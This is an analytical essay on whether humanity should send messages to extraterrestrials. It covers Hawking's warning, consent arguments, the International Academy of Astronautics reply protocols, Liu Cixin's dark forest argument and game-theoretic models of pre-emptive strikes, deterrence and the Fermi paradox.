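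The comparison with Columbus can help us estimate only that size. It is a single case, so it can't give us the probabilities on which ⟨*M*⟩ also depends. Mariscal adds that it would be irrational to go to great lengths to compete with strangers just because one had learned that they exist. That is a reason to think a deliberate attack is unlikely, though it assumes that aliens would see nothing to fear in us.

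### Whether waiting would teach us anything

Haqq-Misra claims to prove that no information short of an actual detection could settle the sign of ⟨*M*⟩. He relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no general method can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Haqq-Misra imagines a program that stops only if another program has found out whether contact would be good or bad, and he concludes from Turing's result that the question about contact is undecidable too.

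The proof runs in the wrong direction. To show that a question is undecidable, one has to show that answering it would solve the halting problem. Haqq-Misra shows only that a solution to the halting problem would help with the question about contact. The same is true of easy questions. For example, one can write a program that stops only if 7 is prime, but whether 7 is prime is still decidable.

His practical point doesn't depend on the proof, and he tells readers who find it obvious that they can skip it. Nobody has observed alien behaviour, and years of discussion will not change that. He concludes that a moratorium "until we know more" would last until SETI succeeds. But this overlooks *p*. Telescopes could show that the planets around a target star are lifeless, or that one of them has signs of industry, and either finding would change the value of a message without revealing anyone's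 intentions. Haqq-Misra and colleagues themselves suggested in their earlier study that such observations might help with the decision.

Haqq-Misra offers three policies for deciding without that knowledge:

- **Precautionary malevolence** assumes that ⟨*M*⟩ is negative, so nobody should transmit until SETI finds something.
- **Assumed benevolence** treats ⟨*M*⟩ as positive and allows METI wherever the likely benefit justifies the cost.
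- **Preliminary neutrality** sets ⟨*M*⟩ at zero. The only objection to METI is then its cost, which private funders may choose to bear. If either SETI or METI succeeds, all transmissions stop while the world discusses what to do.

Hawking's advice to wait until humans have "developed a bit further" fits a variant of precautionary malevolence that Haqq-Misra criticises. He asks why people should search at all if they will not be ready to reply for hundreds or thousands of years. Hawking could reasonably have answered that finding another civilisation would be a great discovery even if nobody ever replied. Baum and colleagues count such a discovery as a benefit in its own right.

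Preliminary neutrality sets ⟨*M*⟩ at zero, which is as much a guess as any other number, even if it sounds more modest. Not knowing whether ⟨*M*⟩ is positive or negative is no reason to think that the good and bad outcomes cancel out. The policy also lets those who are willing to pay for a message decide for everyone who might suffer from it.

### Who has agreed to the risk

*Hawking and the METI Hawks* (2017), by the Clemson University philosopher Kelly C. Smith, addresses that last problem. It appeared in the same symposium on Hawking's warning as the articles by Trerise and Mariscal. Smith thinks Hawking was right to oppose METI, but for the wrong reason. He thinks the level of risk does not settle the matter, because all of humanity must explicitly accept any risk that a message would impose on it. In a later chapter, *METI or REGRETTI* (2020), he compares this to informed consent and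 recommends that researchers develop explicit standards and establish them in "soft law", rules that guide behaviour without being legally binding.

This argument avoids most of the problems with the Columbus analogy. Smith does not have to estimate ⟨*M*⟩, just as a surgeon needs a patient's consent even for a safe operation. But Smith cannot ignore the size of the risk completely, because almost everything people do imposes some tiny risk on strangers, and nobody asks all of humanity before driving a car. If METI is different, it is because the harm could be worldwide and permanent. So the argument works only if a catastrophe is at least a serious possibility.

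Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017) reports Shostak's practical reply that any meeting on the subject would be bound to decide against transmitting, because nobody can show that the risk is zero. Requiring consent would then amount to a permanent ban. The article agrees with his prediction but asks whether humanity wants to be "forever shackled by fear". However, the prediction may be too gloomy. Baum and colleagues cite surveys in which many people around the world expected contact to benefit humanity, so a wider public might accept a risk that a committee of specialists would reject. And if people did refuse after a fair discussion, the procedure would not be bad just because METI's supporters disliked the answer.

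Zaitsev's complaint about radar is a better reply to Smith, since nobody asked humanity's permission for that either. But radar warns of missiles and finds asteroids that could hit Earth, so the people it exposes to the risk also benefit, while METI's benefits are much more speculative. Vakoch and Zaitsev can answer that silence has a downside too. Vakoch's contribution to the symposium, *Hawking's fear of an alien invasion may explain the Fermi Paradox* (2017), suggests that other civilisations may be quiet because they share Hawking's fear. If everyone listens and nobody transmits, all of them may miss a beneficial contact. But a shared fear would explain the silence whether or not the fear was justified.

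Unanimous agreement among billions of people is impossible, so some institution would have to decide for them. Not every objection to sending messages depends on such a decision. Centauri Dreams reports that Frank Drake, who sent the 1974 message, came to oppose sending more mainly because he would rather spend the money on listening.

### The rules on replying

In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics, an independent organisation of space specialists, adopted its first declaration on what to do after detecting aliens. In it, the academy asked that nobody send a response until after international consultations. In 1995 the academy's SETI committee drafted a second declaration, about sending communications. The academy took both documents to a United Nations committee in 2000, along with a proposal for reaching international decisions on transmissions. According to *METI* (Benford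 and Benford, 2017), the UN "noted the report and filed it".

The SETI committee shortened and updated the 1989 text in 2010, and in 2022 it set up a group to revise it again. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes how that group struggled with the clause on replies. The group's October 2024 draft used stronger wording than the 2010 version. In August 2025 the group offered a less stringent alternative for discussion and expected further debate. By September it had settled on a sentence stating that no reply should be sent while consultations were pending.

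That sentence remains in principle 7 of the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June. The consultations should take place through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, but the academy leaves their procedure to a separate agreement that does not yet exist. In a press release four days later, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) called this the "No Reply" consensus and said that the revision had involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. The drafting group had invited about that many people to comment in August 2025, and 30 of them answered its main questionnaire.

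The declaration is voluntary. The drafting group chose to treat it as the shared responsibility of SETI researchers rather than ask institutions to sign it. It has no penalties and cannot bind a government or a private company with a transmitter. Principle 7 is close to Hawking's advice about "answering back", but it leaves the decision to an international process, while Hawking would have waited for humans to develop further.

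Footnote 2 of the declaration excludes messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) as a "separate and distinct subject". Fifteen years after Billingham and Benford asked for consultation before any transmission, the academy still has no rule for messages sent before a detection. An astronomer who detected a signal from Luyten's Star would be expected to wait for the United Nations before answering, but the declaration does not restrict sending messages there before a signal is detected.

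## The dark forest argument and how it differs from Hawking's

The Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin gave a different reason to fear contact in his 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*. His aliens attack because they can't be sure that anyone else is safe to leave alone, whether or not they want anything Earth has.

In the opening chapter, published in English as *The Dark Forest, Prologue* (Liu, 2015), a retired astrophysicist called Ye Wenjie suggests that a younger sociologist, Luo Ji, should found a science of "cosmic sociology". She gives him two axioms and names two further concepts, which he has to work out for himself. Together they make four premises:

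1. Survival is a civilisation's primary need.
2. Civilisations keep growing, but the total amount of matter in the universe stays the same.
3. Neither of two civilisations can verify the other's intentions. Liu calls this the chain of suspicion.
4. A weak civilisation may leap ahead before a message can reach it and a reply come back. Liu calls this the technological explosion.

Zhang (2024), in *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival*, explains why the third premise involves a chain of doubts. Civilisation A cannot tell whether B is benevolent, whether B thinks A is benevolent, what B believes A thinks of B, and so on. Two peaceful civilisations could therefore endanger each other, because either might attack out of mistaken fear.

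The fourth premise rules out waiting to see what B does. If B is 100 light years away, A sees it as it was a century ago and would wait 200 years for a reply to a message. Humans went from the first radio transmitters to the first satellites in about 60 years. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes the extreme case of a civilisation travelling at close to the speed of light. Its clocks run slowly compared with everyone else's, so from its point of view rivals can arise very fast, and this gives it a strong motive to hide or strike first.

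Suppose A detects B. If A announces itself, B learns where A is and can attack. If A stays quiet and leaves B alone, B may find A later, when B is stronger. A can remove that danger by destroying B now. B would reason the same way about A, so each should hide, and each should strike if it finds the other. Liu compares every civilisation to an armed hunter creeping through a dark forest. If the hunter meets anyone else, he can only "open fire and eliminate them". In the passage that Big Think quotes, Liu compares humanity to a stupid child who has lit a bonfire and stands beside it shouting.

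Changkun Ou's *Dark Forest Theory*, a formal derivation posted online in 2026, shows that Liu's two axioms alone imply at most some pressure towards conflict. To reach Liu's conclusion, Ou needs five more conditions, two of which make the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion precise. If any one of the five is dropped, part of the conclusion can fail.

### Fear instead of want

Hawking's nomads attack because they want planets to mine, and they win because they are far stronger. Liu's hunters act from fear, so they might strike an equal, or a weaker civilisation that could catch up. Columbus fits only Hawking's pattern, because he was looking for wealth, not acting from fear of the Taíno. *Place Your Bets*, a post on Brian Koberlein's website, similarly argues that Europeans came to the Americas intending to subjugate and exploit, whereas first contact with aliens would more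 likely be by radio, where game theory is a better guide than the history of conquest.

Hawking's aliens become more dangerous the stronger they are relative to us, whereas Liu's should become less dangerous. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, points out that destroying a species that could never threaten you does nothing for your security. He thinks the most dangerous neighbour would be a civilisation confined to one planetary system, which could lose everything in a single attack. It would have reason to fear anyone with fast spacecraft, because a one-tonne probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light carries about twice the energy of the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded.

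Liu's fourth premise is a reply to this, since a strong civilisation cannot be certain that its lead will last. That is plausible if the lead is a few centuries, but much less so if it is billions of years, which Hawking considered possible in 2015.

Some objections to Hawking have little force against Liu. It doesn't help much if old civilisations have outgrown greed and cruelty, because the chain of suspicion can trap peaceful ones too. Davies's suggestion that aliens might see humans as a menace is similar to Liu's argument. But his question of why nobody took Earth long ago also applies to Liu. Korhonen notes that an ancient and hostile civilisation would have had time to station automated sentinels around most stars. Waiting until its victims had developed technology would be a poor strategy.

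Under both arguments, people should neither announce themselves nor answer a signal. Hawking wanted to keep listening, though, and his advice allowed for a reply once humans had "developed a bit further". On Liu's premises, further development would make humans more frightening to their neighbours, so there may never be a safe time to reply. Hawking also never proposed attacking anyone, whereas people who accepted all of Liu's reasoning would conclude that they should destroy the first civilisation they found.

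### The Hobbesian trap

*The Dark Forest Rule* (2015), by Chao Yu, compares Liu's universe to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", in which people live without any authority to protect them from one another. In a Hobbesian trap, two parties who would both prefer peace attack because each fears the other will attack first.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A and B must each decide whether to strike, without knowing what the other will do. Higher numbers are better.

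| | B refrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A strikes** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Peace is the best outcome for both, and neither gains by attacking a party that refrains. Now let *q* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will refrain. The expected results for A are

restraint: 4*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 4*q*

striking: 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*

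Restraint is better only if 4*q* > 2 + *q*, or *q* > 2/3. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will refrain, restraint is worth 2.4 and striking 2.6, so A strikes even though it expects B to be peaceful. B faces the same calculation, and each knows this about the other, so each has another reason to doubt that the other will refrain.

The trust required depends on how bad it is to be struck. If the victim's payoff were −100 instead of 0, to represent extinction, *q* would have to exceed about 0.99. But a conqueror like Columbus gains more by attacking a peaceful party than by leaving it alone, so he would attack even if he trusted it completely.

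Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue in *A Game of Stars* that civilisations separated by light years could not try to talk as enemies on Earth can, because signals alone cannot establish meaning. They adopt the view that words get their meaning from how people use them in a context, so someone can learn a completely unknown language only by interacting with its speakers and watching what they do when they say things. Radio signals provide no shared setting, and each answer takes years. Distrust would therefore persist, and striking would look safer to each side. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that it would be dangerous to spread the location of an alien civilisation.

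Their view of language may be too strict, since both sides could observe the same stars and might build a vocabulary from physics and mathematics. But a shared vocabulary would not help much with distrust, because a hostile civilisation could also send the message "we are peaceful". Korhonen thinks that only a physical visit could verify such a claim. Liu's aliens, the Trisolarans, don't have this problem among themselves, because they can see one another's thoughts. When a human tells them about a wolf that disguises itself as a grandmother, they cannot understand why the children open the door.

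Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis take their game from the Cold War. Dam (2026) reports in *First Attack, Final Offensive* that they say attacking first would be humanity's "risk dominant strategy", but add that it might be premature to conclude that we ought to do it. The main replies to their two-player game add other players.

### Unseen neighbours

Even in Liu's novels, humans and Trisolarans keep the peace for a while. Luo Ji holds off a Trisolaran invasion by threatening to broadcast the position of their planet, which would expose it to attack by other civilizations. The threat works only while the Trisolarans believe he would carry it out. Zhang recounts that they put his "degree of deterrence" at about 90% and his successor's at 10%, and that they attack as soon as she takes over.

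Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that finding one civilisation nearby would be evidence of many more unseen ones. If so many exist and the neighbour is still there, something may be stopping them from attacking one another. If each side concluded that the other was unlikely to attack, they would avoid the trap. In the invented example, the discovery would raise *q* above 2/3.

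However, both sides have to draw this conclusion, and each has to trust that the other has done so. The neighbour's survival is also weak evidence of restraint if the neighbour has only recently become detectable or has survived by hiding. Jebari and Asker leave open what the mechanism might be.

Korhonen suggests one, which is fear of punishment. An attacker would have to find all the important targets, hit them, destroy the victim's ability to retaliate for good, and have no other civilisation able and willing to attack it in response. The chance of punishment is therefore

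*P*(punished) = 1 − *P*(identified) × *P*(hit) × *P*(destroyed) × *P*(no avenger)

If the attacker is 95% sure of each, the chance of punishment is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. At 90%, it is about 34%.

The delay makes it hard to be that sure. Korhonen calculates that if a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would still be about 200 light years apart. By the time an attacker's weapons arrived, its information would be at least 400 years old, and the victims might have colonies elsewhere. Even a few survivors could rebuild. Korhonen says that 5,000 people, growing by 1% a year, would reach seven billion in little more than 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400, but that is still a short respite for a civilisation that attacked to secure its long-term future.

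For comparison, Korhonen cites a study that treated the ability to destroy any ten cities as enough to deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities hold about 8% of the country's people, and a 0.185 chance of losing a home planet looks worse than losing them. But doing nothing also carries a risk, and an attacker that thought its neighbour had an even chance of destroying it might accept a 0.185 risk of punishment. Korhonen's figures therefore make the strongest case against attacking civilisations that have shown no hostility. *Colder Wars*, an essay on Gwern.net, argues instead that mutual deterrence will fail in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed.

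Korhonen also disagrees with the advice that Hawking and Liu share. He considers METI fairly low-risk, because a suspicious listener would have to wonder whether an apparently weak sender was bait. He imagines a sixteenth-century invader who sees sailing boats off a modern beach resort and assumes that his galleon is safe.

Yu keeps the advice to hide but drops the advice to attack, because a more advanced civilisation might notice the attack and come looking for the attacker. Yu's revised rule is to use concealment "to avoid unknown risks". This is close to Hawking's position, but in the passages Dam quotes, Yu also advises against observing other civilisations.

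Liu's argument assumes a forest full of hidden hunters, but the more hunters there are, the riskier it is to fire a shot. Liu's defenders can answer that a strike might be untraceable. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) studies a game in which many civilisations discover a planet and any of them can destroy it anonymously. Each wants the planet gone but would rather another civilisation carried out the attack. According to Dam's summary, as the number of civilisations grows, the chance that at least one attacks approaches 1 − *c*/*v*, where *c* is the cost of attacking and *v* is the value of removing the threat. If the cost were a tenth of the value, that chance would be about 90%. So if attackers can stay anonymous, having many neighbours offers little protection.

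### How far unseen parties limit the case for striking

Harvey Dam, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike and found that ten assume a fixed, known set of players. Dam asks what happens when a civilisation can never be sure it has found everyone nearby.

In Dam's main example, the case for striking is about as strong as it could be, because the neighbour is a known aggressor that will attack at every step after the first. The example has three time steps, and Dam calculates the expected number of steps that the defender is alive to start. The defender has a 0.9 chance of surviving any step in which nobody attacks it. The aggressor's attack succeeds with probability 0.99, and the defender's strike with probability 0.9.

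If the defender does nothing, it is certain to be there at step one and has a 0.9 chance of reaching step two. The aggressor then attacks, and the defender's chance of reaching step three falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0081. Adding the three probabilities gives an expected total of about 1.91 steps.

If the defender strikes in step one, there is a 0.9 chance that no aggressor remains to attack in step two. The chance of reaching step three is 0.9 × 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01), or about 0.730, and the total is 2.63 steps. Striking is therefore better by about 0.722 steps if nobody else is involved.

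But an unseen party might be about to destroy the aggressor anyway. It might also protect the defender if the defender has held back, and attack it if it has struck. In the worst case, striking would then cost the defender nearly 0.9 steps compared with doing nothing. If *w* is the probability that an unseen party acts at all, striking is sure to remain the better choice only while

0.722(1 − *w*) ≥ 0.9*w*

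which gives a limit for *w* of about 0.445. The limit is 0.398 when there are six steps after the first, and 0.039 when there are two hundred. It falls because the defender has a one in ten chance of dying at every step even when nobody attacks. Removing the aggressor can therefore never gain it more than about eight steps, however long the game lasts, whereas a powerful protector might keep it alive for nearly all two hundred.

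The very low figure depends on such protectors. If unseen parties can attack but never help, the limit over two hundred steps is 0.474. The limit also depends on how far away the unseen parties are. Over six steps, it rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if none is close enough to respond before the fifth. Above the limit, whether striking is the better choice depends on what one believes the unseen parties would do.

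Dam's result undermines Liu's claim that the hunter can do only one thing. Liu's hunters have a weaker case than Dam's defender, since they don't know that the stranger is hostile and they believe the forest is full of others. But the result is not an argument for peace. If a reply could come in the next step, the limit is also below one half for doing nothing and for cooperating, so none of these choices is safe without some assumption about who else is out there.

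### What the silence tells us

Liu's proposed answer to the Fermi paradox is that all other civilisations are hiding or dead. Vakoch's suggestion that other civilisations share Hawking's fear is milder, because it doesn't require any civilisation to destroy others.

Hiding does not have to come from fear either. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) argues that if technological civilisations have been common in the galaxy's history, they are most plausibly hiding from us. It favours the "zoo hypothesis", in which they leave Earth in its natural state, much as people might protect a nature reserve. The only alternative it considers viable is that such civilisations have been very rare.

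Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, object that any explanation based on how aliens behave must hold for nearly all of them. If there were 10,000 civilisations in the galaxy and 99% of them hid, 100 would still be visible. Vakoch's suggestion is vulnerable to this objection, because a shared fear would have to keep nearly all civilisations silent despite their differences in biology, politics and curiosity, and it has not stopped people on Earth from transmitting.

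Liu has a better answer, since in his forest the hunters destroy anyone who doesn't hide. But the signals a civilisation had already sent would keep spreading after its destruction, as Earth's radio leakage would if Earth vanished tomorrow. If careless civilisations kept appearing, we should therefore detect some stray broadcasts, unless the hunters find their victims very early or the signals are too faint for our telescopes.

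Sandberg and colleagues also question whether the silence needs a special explanation. People often estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying best guesses for several factors, such as how often life begins on a suitable planet. This hides how uncertain the guesses are. In a simplified example, nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives one chance in a billion, or about 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars, so an empty galaxy seems almost impossible. When each factor is allowed to vary across its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time.

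They then used ranges based on current science, with the greatest uncertainty over how easily life begins. Before taking the silence into account, they found a 52% chance that humans are alone in the galaxy. After taking it into account, they put that chance between 53% and 99.6%, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe between 39% and 85%. Failing to find signals from nearby stars changes the estimates only slightly. The high figures arise because nobody seems to have settled our part of the galaxy, which is weaker evidence if civilisations hide or choose to stay at home.

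These percentages depend on judgements about the origin of life that could change. But the possibility that civilisations are hiding cannot push the chance that we are alone in the galaxy below its starting point, which is 52% on these figures. Someone certain that every civilisation hides perfectly would learn nothing from the silence and would stay at 52%.
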